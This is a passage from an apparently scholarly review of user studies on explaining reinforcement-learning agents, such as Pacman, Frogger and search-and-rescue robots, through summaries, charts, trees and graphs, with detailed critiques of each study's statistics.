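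Lage and colleagues concluded from the variety of reasoning in their grid task that summaries should adapt to the person. In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar built a system that does this by quizzing the user. It keeps a list of policies the user might think the robot follows, and asks "What do you think the robot will do in this scenario?" in the states where the answer would best distinguish between them. After each quiz, it updates its estimates of what the user believes and how well they comprehend the examples, then chooses examples to move their beliefs toward the robot's real policy before the next quiz. Qian and colleagues report that simulations and a randomized study with 30 people both supported personalized summaries, though 30 people is a small sample for comparing methods.

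## Predicting behavior from text, graphs and collected data

A statistic, diagram or sentence can show a pattern in an agent's behavior directly, which should save effort and prevent some of the mistakes people make when they learn from one-sided examples. But the designer has to decide in advance which patterns to include. In experiments on these formats, participants also answer questions about more than the agent's next move, and many of these are about which robots work together or the order in which they do things.

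### Data on the agent's play

For the master's thesis *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson trained eight agents to play Ms. Pacman, an Atari game much like the Pacman described above. The agents learned with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. Pierson altered HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to collect a broad range of data about each agent's play as well as video clips, and built a separate explanation from the data. Pierson, Arendt and colleagues (2024) later turned the work into a journal article, *Comparing explanations in RL*.

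Each of the study's 232 participants answered questions about two agents, drawn from four of the eight, using a video summary, the data-based explanation or both. They had to predict each agent's next moves, identify the regions of the maze that mattered to it and the risks it faced, and assess its overall capabilities.

The data-based explanation led to more correct answers, but that result covers four quite different tasks. Pierson also concluded that the more helpful explanation can change with the context. The data may have helped a lot with some questions and not at all with others.

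Collected data may help with some predictions more than others. People can come close to answering questions about important regions or general ability from counts taken over a whole run, while a few clips show only a few seconds of play. Data could also help people identify risks, since a record of where the agent lost its lives would include dangers it never learned to recognize, which HIGHLIGHTS can miss. The agent's next move is harder to predict from totals. For example, an agent that turns left at a junction 60 percent of the time may always do so when a ghost is on the right and never otherwise. People couldn't infer that rule from the percentage alone, but they might see it in a clip.

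Everyone in the study saw some explanation, so the result only ranks the formats. (Participants' trust in their assessments didn't directly track their accuracy either.)

Giving people several explanations at once, rather than choosing one, can make their predictions worse. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) found in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that combining two explanations demanded disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, people given both explanations predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

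### A chart and an animation of the same run

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a cleaner test of format, because they used a chart and an animation to present the same kind of information. Their agents were teams of robots on a search-and-rescue mission. In one example, a drone and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, put out a fire and clear an obstacle, and some of these tasks take two robots. They made each chart in three steps:

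1. The program describes every situation by a few yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim, and counts how often the team moves from one such description to another. The example has 63 descriptions and 577 transitions between them.
2. It finds the most probable route from the start to the end of the mission. Probabilities multiply along a route, so the program gives each transition of probability *p* a length of −log *p* and looks for the shortest path.
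3. It keeps only the moments when a robot completes a task and puts them in a chart, with a row for each robot and a column for each moment.

For the example team, the chart shows the drone and ground robot 2 rescuing the victim, then both ground robots clearing the obstacle, then the drone putting out the fire.

In one study, 116 people answered two questions using charts and two using animations of the most probable run. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. A sample question about which robots are required to clear an obstacle has seven combinations to choose from, so guessing on two such questions would yield an average of about 0.3 correct answers.

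The reported test, t(462), seems to treat all 464 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them. A paired test on 116 people would have 115 degrees of freedom. The difference would still be significant in that test, because the reported averages and spreads would give a t of more than 9 even with the least favorable correlation between people's scores in the two formats.

The meaning of this result is less clear because the chart lists the robots beside each task. Participants could read the answer off the chart, while people watching the animation had to notice which robots were at the obstacle and remember them. The study therefore tested looking up information more than anticipating behavior in a new situation. The animations also showed a whole run instead of selected important moments, so a HIGHLIGHTS video might have led to better or worse predictions.

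Neither experiment shows that any format is reliably better than video in general. Stated facts work better than video when the question is about one of those facts, such as which robots cooperate. Pierson did ask about next moves, but the overall advantage of the data doesn't establish an advantage on those questions. The user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025) had no prediction task, so it doesn't show whether the language-model summaries described earlier help people predict behavior.

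### Policy graphs for one agent and for a team

An abstract policy graph should suit prediction well, since its arrows show what the agent tends to do next. But Topin and Veloso evaluated theirs computationally, by measuring the growth in size described earlier and checking whether the graphs captured the relationships built into the test tasks. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes this evaluation as computational, and objects that a related method for producing decision trees lacks human experiments to support the claim that people find the trees easier to interpret. A graph's small size is only indirect evidence that anyone can use it to predict an agent's behavior.

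In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng showed people graphs of this kind as a baseline for their own method. They adapted CAPS, the 2022 method that adds plain-language descriptions to a policy graph, from single agents to teams in which each robot acts on its own observations. The program drew one graph per robot from 100 runs, placed the graphs side by side, and highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks.

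The highlighting can badly mislead people about the team. Suppose that three robots share three tasks in the following way:

| Runs out of 100 | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Fire | Obstacle | Victim |
| 30 | Obstacle | Fire | Victim |
| 30 | Obstacle | Victim | Fire |
| **Most frequent task** | Obstacle (60) | Obstacle (40) | Victim (70) |

Each highlight is correct for its own robot, but together they show two robots at the obstacle and none at the fire, which never happened in the 100 runs. Separate graphs also don't show the order of tasks across robots, so a reader can't tell whether robot 1 has to clear the obstacle before robot 2 can reach the fire.

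The researchers' alternative starts from a Hasse diagram, which has a node for each task, labeled with the robots that did it. A path of arrows leads from one task to another only if the first must come before the second, and tasks with no path between them can happen in either order. Each diagram describes a single run, so it can't combine robots' choices from different runs. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, the diagrams had 8 nodes and the side-by-side graphs had 534, though the graphs covered a hundred runs.

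The program converted the diagrams into a table of which robots do which task and a list of ordering rules, so participants didn't have to read the diagrams themselves. It showed the three most frequent plans with their frequencies and marked the most likely one in red.

Twenty people used both formats and answered six questions with each. The questions asked whether certain robots could complete a task, which robots were most likely to do it, and whether one task must always precede another. People averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new format and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference (p ≤ 0.01). If four of the six questions were yes-or-no questions about ability and order, guessing would average two correct answers on those and a little more from the other two, so people using the graphs beat guessing by about one answer at most.

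The researchers report a single total for all three kinds of question, so it's unclear whether the graphs failed mainly on questions about cooperation, likelihood or order. The formats also differed in content and layout, so a table might have helped even without the information about the team. The evidence is indirect for CAPS, because its graphs describe one agent and there is no teamwork to misread.

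### Sentences about when an agent acts

Boggess and colleagues also tested written answers to questions like "When does the drone rescue the victim?" To answer that question, a program sorts the team's situations into those where the drone rescues the victim and those where it doesn't, finds the shortest logical rule that separates the two groups, and puts the rule into words.

An older method, adapted as a baseline, lets the rule refer to any robot or feature. It produces the rule that the drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and ground robot 1 either doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the rule omits that a ground robot has to help. The improved method considers only the robots and features relevant to the task. A person has to supply this knowledge, including which tasks need cooperation.

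The 116 participants used such sentences and maps to decide what the robots would do. On average, they answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered text and 2.3 with the unfiltered text. In the published samples, the "when" and "why not" questions have two possible answers and the "what" question has five, not counting "I don't know." If the other questions followed the same pattern, guessing would score 2.4 on average. So people apparently did no better with the unfiltered sentences than they would have by guessing, even though a program had derived those sentences from the robots' actual behavior.

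People may stop reading text explanations of a policy. In *Why?* (2021), a test of a visual interface called PolicyExplainer, several participants gave up on the text version because they found it too wordy and hard to understand. The study recorded completion times and ratings of understandability, which don't show whether the participants who kept reading could predict the agent's behavior.

Text can also mislead by sounding too certain. In later work on teams, Boggess, Kraus and Feng wrote explanations that distinguish tasks that *must* come first from tasks that *may* need to. In a study of 21 people, participants answered significantly more prediction questions correctly with these explanations than with text that merged a separate explanation for each robot and included no "may" conditions. The benefit appeared for all three types of question ("when," "why not" and "what"). Like the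 comparison of filtered and unfiltered text, this study compared only written explanations, so it doesn't show whether text works better than video.

### Complete and contrastive explanations

A full description of a policy may be long, but if people already know a similar policy, an explanation could describe only the differences. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this idea with decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action.

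Participants predicted an agent's moves in a 20 by 20 maze. They first memorized the policy of a player called Alice, who goes up if her vertical position is below 10, otherwise goes down, and stays put if something blocks her way. A complete tree showed the agent's action at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree showed an action only where the agent differed from Alice, and elsewhere indicated that the agent does the same as Alice. Small trees had 4 or 5 endpoints and large ones 9 or 10.

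The researchers recruited 87 people and kept the 51 who passed the practice questions within two tries. Each made eight predictions with the tree in view, choosing among five actions.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Accuracy with complete tree | Accuracy with contrastive tree | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 0.86 | 0.80 | No significant difference (p = 0.052) |
| Small | Large | 0.83 | 0.72 | Complete faster (p = 0.004) |
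| Large | Large | 0.90 | 0.80 | Complete faster (p < 0.01) |
| Large | Small | 0.84 | 0.92 | No significant difference (p = 0.68) |

Narayanan and colleagues mainly measured response time because they expected accuracy to be high. People used complete trees faster than contrastive ones when both were large or when only the contrastive tree was large. Even a contrastive tree half the size of the complete one saved no time, perhaps because recalling what Alice would do took as long as reading the extra branches. People also rated small complete trees as easier to use than contrastive trees of either size.

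None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but the tests were weak. Each person made only one prediction per tree in each row of the table, and the reported statistics imply that only 8 to 11 people per row were right with one tree and wrong with the other. The 11-point gap in the second row could be real, but so could the drop from 0.92 to 0.84 in the last row, which goes the other way. Contrastive explanations might still help with much more complicated policies, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest, since they kept every tree small enough to display on a screen.

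All eight scores are far above the 0.33 to 0.45 that people scored using selected examples in Lage and colleagues' experiment. But the comparison favors the trees, because Narayanan and colleagues generated their policies at random from a few simple rules instead of training agents, and made sure that each tree matched its policy in at least 99 percent of tested states. Participants could find every answer by following the branches, while people using examples had to extrapolate. A tree that described a trained neural network this accurately could be far too large to read, and a readable one might often give the wrong action.

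### Causal graphs and simplified copies

Researchers also continue to use action prediction to test explanations that don't summarize a policy in the same sense. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) estimates which features of a game influence which others and draws the result as a graph, either for the whole game or for a single moment. In an automatic test on four games, without human participants, predictions from the single-moment graphs matched the agent's action in 86 to 91 percent of cases. Predictions from ordinary decision trees matched it in 80 to 94 percent, and were more accurate than the graphs only in CartPole, the simplest game. The test included only cases where the graph identified some cause of the action.

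Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later in a simple strategy game. All eight answered correctly when they had the causal graph, compared with four when they had scores for each feature's contribution and could look back at earlier moments. Each person answered one question per condition, so four did better with the graph and none did worse, which would give p = 0.125 on a simple sign test. Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory.

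In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to copy a neural network's actions. They gave 50 people a tree for Ms. Pacman and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose. They chart the answers but give no accuracy figure, and there is some doubt about which tree people used. The published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, many of them in the thousands, but the tree they are supposedly based on first tests whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81. The features are also unnamed outputs of an image-processing network, so participants could follow the branches but could not connect them with ghosts or pellets.

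Someone who predicts a tree's action correctly can also still be wrong about the agent's. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, one of the trees matched the agent's action in 78 percent of states, so someone who read that tree perfectly would still mispredict the agent in the other 22 percent.

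## Choosing the better of two agents

Choosing the better of two agents is less demanding than predicting an agent's moves, and summaries of important moments have produced some of their best results on this task. Comparing scores with chance is also more informative here, because people have no prior reason to favor either agent if the two are labeled only Player A and Player B. A group that saw no summary would get about half the choices right, so any reliable improvement on that comes from the summaries.

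### Pacman players with more and less training

Amir and Amir ran two experiments with their three Pacman players, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants read a tutorial, passed a quiz on the rules, and then chose which of two players they wanted to play for them. In the first experiment, 40 people made nine choices each. They saw every pairing three times, once with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, once with random summaries, and once with the first clips of each player's run.

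The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the number of right answers for every wrong one, so a success rate of 60 percent means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio is the odds under one method divided by the odds under another. If people got 60 percent right with random summaries, an odds ratio of 2.38 for another method would mean odds of 1.5 × 2.38 = 3.57 with that method, or a success rate of about 78 percent. Amir and Amir describe ratios from 1.5 to 3 as small effects, from 3 to 5 as medium, and above 5 as large.

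| Comparison | Odds ratio | Success rate if the weaker method gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips, Experiment 1 | 12.09 | 95% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random, Experiment 1 | 2.38 | 78% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random, Experiment 2 | 3.06 | 82% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random, Experiment 2 | 5.15 | 89% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, closest pair only, Experiment 2 | 4.2 | 86% |

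The last column applies all the ratios to the same hypothetical baseline to make them easier to compare. The real baselines differed across pairs of players.

All five differences were statistically significant, although one of the printed p-values is wrong. For HIGHLIGHTS against random summaries in the first experiment, Amir and Amir report a chi-square of 6.93 and p = 0.001. With one degree of freedom, that chi-square corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, which is still significant but weaker evidence. Elsewhere, the same paper reports p = 0.008 for a chi-square of 6.96.

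The ratio of 12.09 probably reflects the weakness of the first clips as much as the strength of HIGHLIGHTS. The best player took more risks early on, and people who saw only that part of its play thought it was reckless. One participant expected its "risky turns" to end its game before the other player's. The first clips were most misleading for what should have been the easiest pair, the 200-game player against the 2,000-game player. The best player stood out because it could both escape ghosts and reach the power pellets that let it eat them. The HIGHLIGHTS summary and some of the random ones showed this, but the first clips didn't, so going near a ghost looked like poor judgment.

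The three pairs differ a lot in difficulty. Average scores are 470 points apart for the 200- and 400-game players, 1,094 apart for the 400- and 2,000-game players, and 1,564 apart for the 200- and 2,000-game players. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly beat random summaries only for the 400- and 2,000-game players. Amir and Amir suggest that the closest pair is hard to judge with any summary and the most unequal pair is easy to judge even with random ones.

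The second experiment makes that explanation less convincing. HIGHLIGHTS beat random summaries on all three pairs, both among the 48 new participants and when the researchers pooled the two experiments. The first experiment had only 40 choices per method for each pair, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 15 percentage points. HIGHLIGHTS probably beats random summaries at all three levels of difficulty.

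The second experiment also compared HIGHLIGHTS with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that avoids similar clips. People did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV only on the closest pair (odds ratio 4.2, p = 0.007). Their explanations suggest this was because the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the 200-game player included a clip of a ghost catching it, while the summary of the 400-game player showed it eating ghosts. People using basic HIGHLIGHTS did worse on this pair than the first experiment's participants had, which could have exaggerated the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. But the advantage remained significant when Amir and Amir added the answers from the first experiment.

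Relying so heavily on one or two clips makes the statistics less reliable. Participants could get different random summaries, but apparently everyone saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of a given player. The tests therefore account for differences between people but not for luck in what the algorithm found in 50 games. If another 50 games had produced a summary in which the 200-game player always escaped, the advantage on the closest pair might have disappeared.

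Some participants also chose for reasons that had little to do with how the agents played. The researchers hid the score, but the maze still showed how many pellets were left, and one person wrote, "B has more of the screen cleared." Explanations like this were more common for the closest pair. A nearly empty maze is good evidence of a strong player, so someone who only wants to pick the winner is right to use it.

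### Agents with different goals

The agents in those experiments learned from seven hand-made features of the game and differed only in how long they had trained. Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would also help with neural networks that learn from the pixels of the Atari version. Their three agents, described earlier, trained for the same amount of time but with different rewards.

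Huber and colleagues assigned 133 people to four groups. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries and two saw random ones. One group in each pair also saw *saliency maps*, a green overlay on the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. After a task about the agents' strategies, participants compared the agents two at a time, and the correct answer was the agent with the higher average game score. The researchers excluded 11 people who hadn't watched the videos attentively enough, judging by how often they paused a video or let it finish.

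| Share of correct choices | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random summary | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| p-value for the difference | 0.014 | 0.18 |

Without the maps, people made an average of 2.1 correct choices out of 3 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 1.63 with random summaries. Guessing would give 1.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the random-summary group runs from 1.34 to 1.91, so people may have learned nothing from those clips about which agent was better. The interval for the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group, from 1.83 to 2.33, is entirely above guessing. This shows that people learned something from the selected clips, which a better score than random summaries would not show by itself. The gain over random summaries was modest, at about half a correct choice out of three.

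The tests were one-sided, so they could detect an advantage only in the predicted direction. One sign of this is the p-value of 0.965 in the strategy task, where the group the researchers expected to do better scored about half as much as the other. A two-sided test would raise the p-value of 0.014 to about 0.03, which is still significant.

Among people who saw saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had no significant advantage over random summaries. The gap narrowed because the random-summary group did better with the maps, not because the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group did worse. Perhaps the maps partly made up for less informative clips. But the random-summary group's improvement wasn't quite significant (p = 0.062), and few participants mentioned the maps when they explained their choices. With about 30 people per group, the study was too small to distinguish a gain of 16 percentage points from one of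 6, so it remains unclear whether good clips help less when people also have saliency maps.

"Better" is also harder to define when agents have different goals. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which used a similar comparison task, reports scores and survival times for its three Pacman agents. The "blue-ghost" agent averaged 2,036 points and survived for 708 steps. The "fear-ghosts" agent averaged 944 points but survived for 6,490 steps, about nine times as long. Someone who wanted a cautious player would reasonably choose the second, but would be wrong if the experimenter judged the agents by points. In ordinary life there may be no correct answer. *I Don't Think So* points out that some people want the safest possible self-driving car, while others would accept a little more risk to arrive sooner.

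### Showing where two agents disagree

In all these experiments, the algorithm summarized each agent separately, which, as noted earlier, can make different agents look alike. Agents are also hard to compare when their highlights come from different situations. If one clip shows Player A escaping from two ghosts and another shows Player B heading for a power pellet, the viewer doesn't see what either player would have done in the other's position.

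In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir propose an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that builds one summary for both agents. It works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step the program also asks which action the other agent would take.
2. When the two actions differ, the program lets the other agent play on from that state for a few steps and records where it ends up. It then returns to the state where they disagreed, and the leader continues.
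3. After ten games the program scores every disagreement by how far apart the two agents ended up in value.
4. It picks the five highest-scoring disagreements, leaving out clips that overlap too much or that start or end in the same state.
5. The agents swap roles and the program repeats the process, because the leader determines which parts of the game come up.

Each clip shows both agents on the screen at once, starting from the same situation.

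The score in step 3 needs some care because the agents' Q-values may be on different scales. The program first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1:

*Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)*

The value *V(s)* of a state is then the leader's highest rescaled Q-value there plus the other agent's. The importance of a disagreement is

*|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|*

where *s_L* is the state the leader has reached after a fixed number of steps and *s_D* is the state the other agent has reached. Suppose one frog ends up on a log near its goal, which the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other is stuck by the road, which they value at 0.4 and 0.3. The disagreement scores |1.7 − 0.7| = 1.0. If two cars pass a truck on different sides and end up in the same place, the disagreement scores 0, however strongly the agents differed about which side was better.

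In the first test, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. The expert agent had trained for 2,000 games and averaged 110,000 points. The second had also trained for 2,000 games but was worse at seeing oncoming cars, and averaged 55,000. The third had trained for 1,000 games and averaged 50,000. One group saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries, and the other saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent.

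The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs. The first version of *I Don't Think So* reports effect sizes of 0.488 and 0.486 for the two pairs that include the expert and 0.244 for the third. These are rank-biserial correlations, which equal the difference between two groups' success rates when answers are either right or wrong, so the gaps were about 49, 49 and 24 percentage points. Even if everyone in the DISAGREEMENTS group picked the expert in both of its pairs, only about 51 percent of the HIGHLIGHTS group can have done so in either one, which is no better than guessing, although the expert scored about twice as much as its opponents.

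A single clip may have caused much of this striking failure for HIGHLIGHTS. In the expert's summary, the frog leaps between logs, which many people took for indecision. One participant wrote that the expert seemed "very indecisive" while the weaker player seemed to have a plan. In a separate experiment, Amitai and Amir had found that HIGHLIGHTS helps people compare Frogger players of very different skill. With another set of clips, the gap between the methods might have been much smaller.

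The experiment also changed two things at once. DISAGREEMENTS picks different moments from HIGHLIGHTS, and it shows both agents in the same situation. Some or all of the benefit could have come from seeing the agents side by side, so randomly chosen moments shown that way might have worked nearly as well.

The results were less clear in a test with cars on a simulated highway, where 45 people used both methods. None of the cars was better than the others, so participants had to say which of two cars showed more of a certain trait. The correct answers were based on the cars' rewards. One car's reward favored speed and the right-hand lane, another's distance from all nearby vehicles, and the third's speed and a clear road ahead.

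DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one comparison (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car all happened to show it in the right-hand lane, which made it look like the other car. In the other comparison, people did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, though not significantly (p = 0.187). The clips showed the car that favors a clear road driving fast in an empty lane, which made it look less careful about its distance than it was. Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS. The evidence doesn't settle that, because it comes from 45 people and two comparisons, each partly decided by an unlucky choice of clips.

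The way DISAGREEMENTS scores importance may also suit the Frogger task better than the highway task. The score is high when the agents agree that one of them ended up somewhere worse, which is what a viewer needs to pick the better player. But when two agents want different things, the formula can leave out the clearest examples. Suppose each of two cars strongly prefers where its own choice led, valuing its own end state at 0.9 and the other car's at 0.3. Both end states then have a total value of 1.2, so the disagreement scores 0.

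### Searching for a revealing scenario

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes an experiment that comes closer to separating the effect of the choice of moments from that of the layout. Its robots cross a crowd of ten simulated people without touching anyone. The robots can choose any speed and direction, so two of them almost never act identically, and nearly every state would count as a disagreement. A threshold for how much their actions must differ would help, but someone would have to tune it for each new task.

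Du and colleagues search for whole scenarios instead. Their program controls the simulated environment, gives both robots the same conditions, and earns a reward when they behave differently. At each step, the reward is the sum of squared differences between the robots' actions. At the end, the program earns a further reward for the squared difference between their final states. Without this final reward, the program could favor robots that keep swerving in opposite directions but finish in nearly the same place, and a viewer would learn little from that. Over many attempts, the program learns which conditions make the robots behave differently, and the best scenario becomes the clip.

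The three robots were snapshots of one policy during training, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. The baseline clips also showed two robots facing the same situation, but the program sampled the scenarios at random. The 40 participants first judged pairs of robots and then ranked all three.

| Task | Random scenarios | Searched scenarios | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 54% (65 of 120) | 95% (114 of 120) | 50% |
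| Rank three robots correctly | 30% (12 of 40) | 65% (26 of 40) | 17% |

The layout was the same in both conditions, so the choice of scenario must account for the difference. Seeing two robots side by side in random scenarios barely helped people choose between them. Du and colleagues don't report a significance test, but a gap of 41 percentage points over 240 answers is far too large to be due to chance, even allowing for several answers from each person. But the experiment covers only three robots and a few clips, and it has no HIGHLIGHTS condition, so it can't show whether searching works better than picking important moments for each robot separately.

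A summary of large differences can also mislead. Suppose one agent beats another by 1 point on 17 maps and loses to it by 10 points on the eighteenth. The first agent is better on average, but the map with the largest difference makes it look much worse. Discussing their own clips, Amir and Amir similarly suggested that summaries should tell viewers how often each situation comes up, so that viewers don't give one event too much weight.

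### Judging whether an update helped

People may also have to choose between an old and a new version of the same agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this choice when the update is based on the person's own feedback. Random guessing is not a fair baseline here, because people without a summary still know which version is new and tend to assume that it is better.

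Their agent moves around a small grid, where it gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. The researchers had trained six policies with different priorities, such as a weaker aversion to lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with, and the system then selected the policy that best matched their corrections so far. Participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update, after a warning that updates can make the agent worse.

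The researchers recruited 308 people and analyzed data from 280, in four groups:

- 62 people saw both policies on the board where they had just given feedback.
- 76 saw them on a board chosen at random from a set of 18.
- 73 saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call *salient contrast*.
- 69 saw no comparison and got every update automatically.

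In the last group, 65 percent of updates improved the agent's average score over the 18 boards, so a person who accepted every update would be right about two times in three. A summary is useful only if it helps people beat that baseline, which requires them to reject bad updates without rejecting too many good ones.

The salient-contrast group made the most correct choices by this measure, significantly more than the same-board group (p = 0.003), the random-board group and the automatic group (both p < 0.0001). Its advantage came mainly from updates that made the policy worse. In those cases, people in the salient-contrast group correctly kept the old version 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent in the same-board group. When the update improved the policy, the salient-contrast group was only slightly ahead.

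The ranking changes when the question is whether the update helped on the board where the person gave feedback. The same-board group did best overall on this question, recognizing 89.8 percent of improvements, compared with 77.7 percent for the salient contrast group (p = 0.004). This is unsurprising because the same-board group had just watched both policies play that board. But it shows how an accurate demonstration can lead to a bad decision, because people saw their correction work on that board and assumed that the agent had improved everywhere.

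These p-values are probably too small. For the comparison between the salient-contrast and same-board groups, Solomon and colleagues report a Mann-Whitney *U* of 24,771. With one score per person, *U* could not exceed 62 × 73, or 4,526, so the test must have treated each choice as independent, although most people made several. The figures for harmful updates imply about 77 choices in one group and 69 in the other. A difference of 31 percentage points would probably remain significant in a test that accounted for repeated choices, but smaller differences might not.

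The salient-contrast group's better choices also led to higher-scoring agents. After five rounds, its agents averaged 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 in the automatic group (p < 0.0001). Solomon and colleagues report no significant score advantage over the same-board group, even though that group had accepted more of the harmful updates it saw.

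The method also requires information about how the user values everything the agent does, which would be hard to get outside an experiment. The program uses this information to find the board with the largest difference in score, but it could instead compute which policy is better and tell the user. Demonstrations are most useful when the score omits something people care about, but then the board with the largest difference in score may not show the difference that matters to them.

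*I Don't Think So* and Du and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for differences in what the agents do or in how the agents value the results. That makes their methods easier to apply to a real choice between products, but it also means the program can't identify which differences the user would care about.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) extends such comparisons to coding agents, which write and edit software on a user's instructions. It replays part of a user's own recorded session with three different agents, while a simulated user built from the recording answers in the person's place. In one study, 16 participants first predicted how the agents would rank, then read the replays side by side without knowing which agent was which, and ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough for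 their session.

The numbers of people who changed their ranking and their first choice are both close to what chance would produce. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if the new rankings were unrelated to the predictions, about 13 of the 16 people would have changed their ranking and about 11 their first choice. The replays may have corrected poor predictions, but we would expect the same numbers if people had ranked the anonymous agents at random. The study didn't independently measure which agent was best for each person, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A replay of one session also resembles the same-board demonstrations in the grid experiment, which helped people judge that board but often misled them about other boards.

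## Recognizing an agent's goal or strategy

A person who knows an agent's goal may be able to predict its behavior in situations that no summary covers. In Lage and colleagues' grid, for example, the few people who worked out that the agent was heading for blue squares predicted its moves much better than those who matched cases. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward over a whole run, so a single move may make sense only in light of what comes later. The paper argues that researchers have focused too much on whether people can predict the next action, since someone debugging an agent also needs to know its goal.

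Researchers did not ask participants in the goal-recognition experiments what the agent would do in a new state. That knowing an agent's goal lets people predict its behavior is therefore still an assumption, and it can fail. *From Actions to Words* describes two agents trained to find a key and unlock a door in as few steps as possible. One could see a 7 by 7 area of the grid and the other only a 3 by 3 area. The first succeeded 93 percent of the time and averaged 20 steps per attempt, while the second succeeded 77 percent of the time and averaged 44. Someone who knew only their shared goal would have expected the same moves from both.

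### Naming the objects that matter

In Huber and colleagues' strategy task, people could choose from six objects for each agent: Pacman himself, power pellets, ordinary pellets, ghosts, blue ghosts (the ones Pacman can eat) and cherries. Before the study began, two of the researchers decided how many points each choice would earn for each agent. For the agent rewarded only for power pellets, people gained one point for choosing power pellets and one for choosing Pacman, and lost one for each other object they chose. Anyone who chose more than three objects scored zero. Someone who picked three objects at random would have averaged −1 for this agent.

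The researchers added up each person's points for the three agents:

| Average total score | Random summary | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without saliency maps | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.008 |
| With saliency maps | 0.73 | 2.55 | 0.00003 |

Both differences would remain significant in a two-sided test, and the effects are fairly large. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would have the higher score about 67 percent of the time without the maps and 79 percent with them, counting each tie as half a win.

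Importance scores may suit this task especially well. When an agent is rewarded only for eating power pellets and none is within reach, its choice of move has little effect on its reward. Its Q-values should therefore differ most between moves when it is near a power pellet, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV will tend to select those moments. Random clips would mostly show the agent crossing the maze and eating ordinary pellets, and viewers could easily conclude that ordinary pellets were its goal.

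The gap is wider with saliency maps only because the random-summary group did worse when it had the maps. A two-sided test of that drop would give a p-value of about 0.07, so it could be due to chance, or the maps could have drawn attention to irrelevant objects. Either way, the one-point gap without the maps is probably a better estimate of how much selecting the clips helps.

The score is only a rough measure of whether people recognized a goal, because they also earned points for knowing what information the agent used. Pacman's position was the agents' main source of information, and choosing Pacman seems to have counted as correct for all three agents. If so, a participant who chose only Pacman every time would have scored 3, above every group's average, without learning anything about the agents' goals. Huber and colleagues also counted how often people identified each agent's specific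 goal. People did so more often with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, both when choosing objects and when describing the strategy in their own words, but the researchers report no significance test for these counts.

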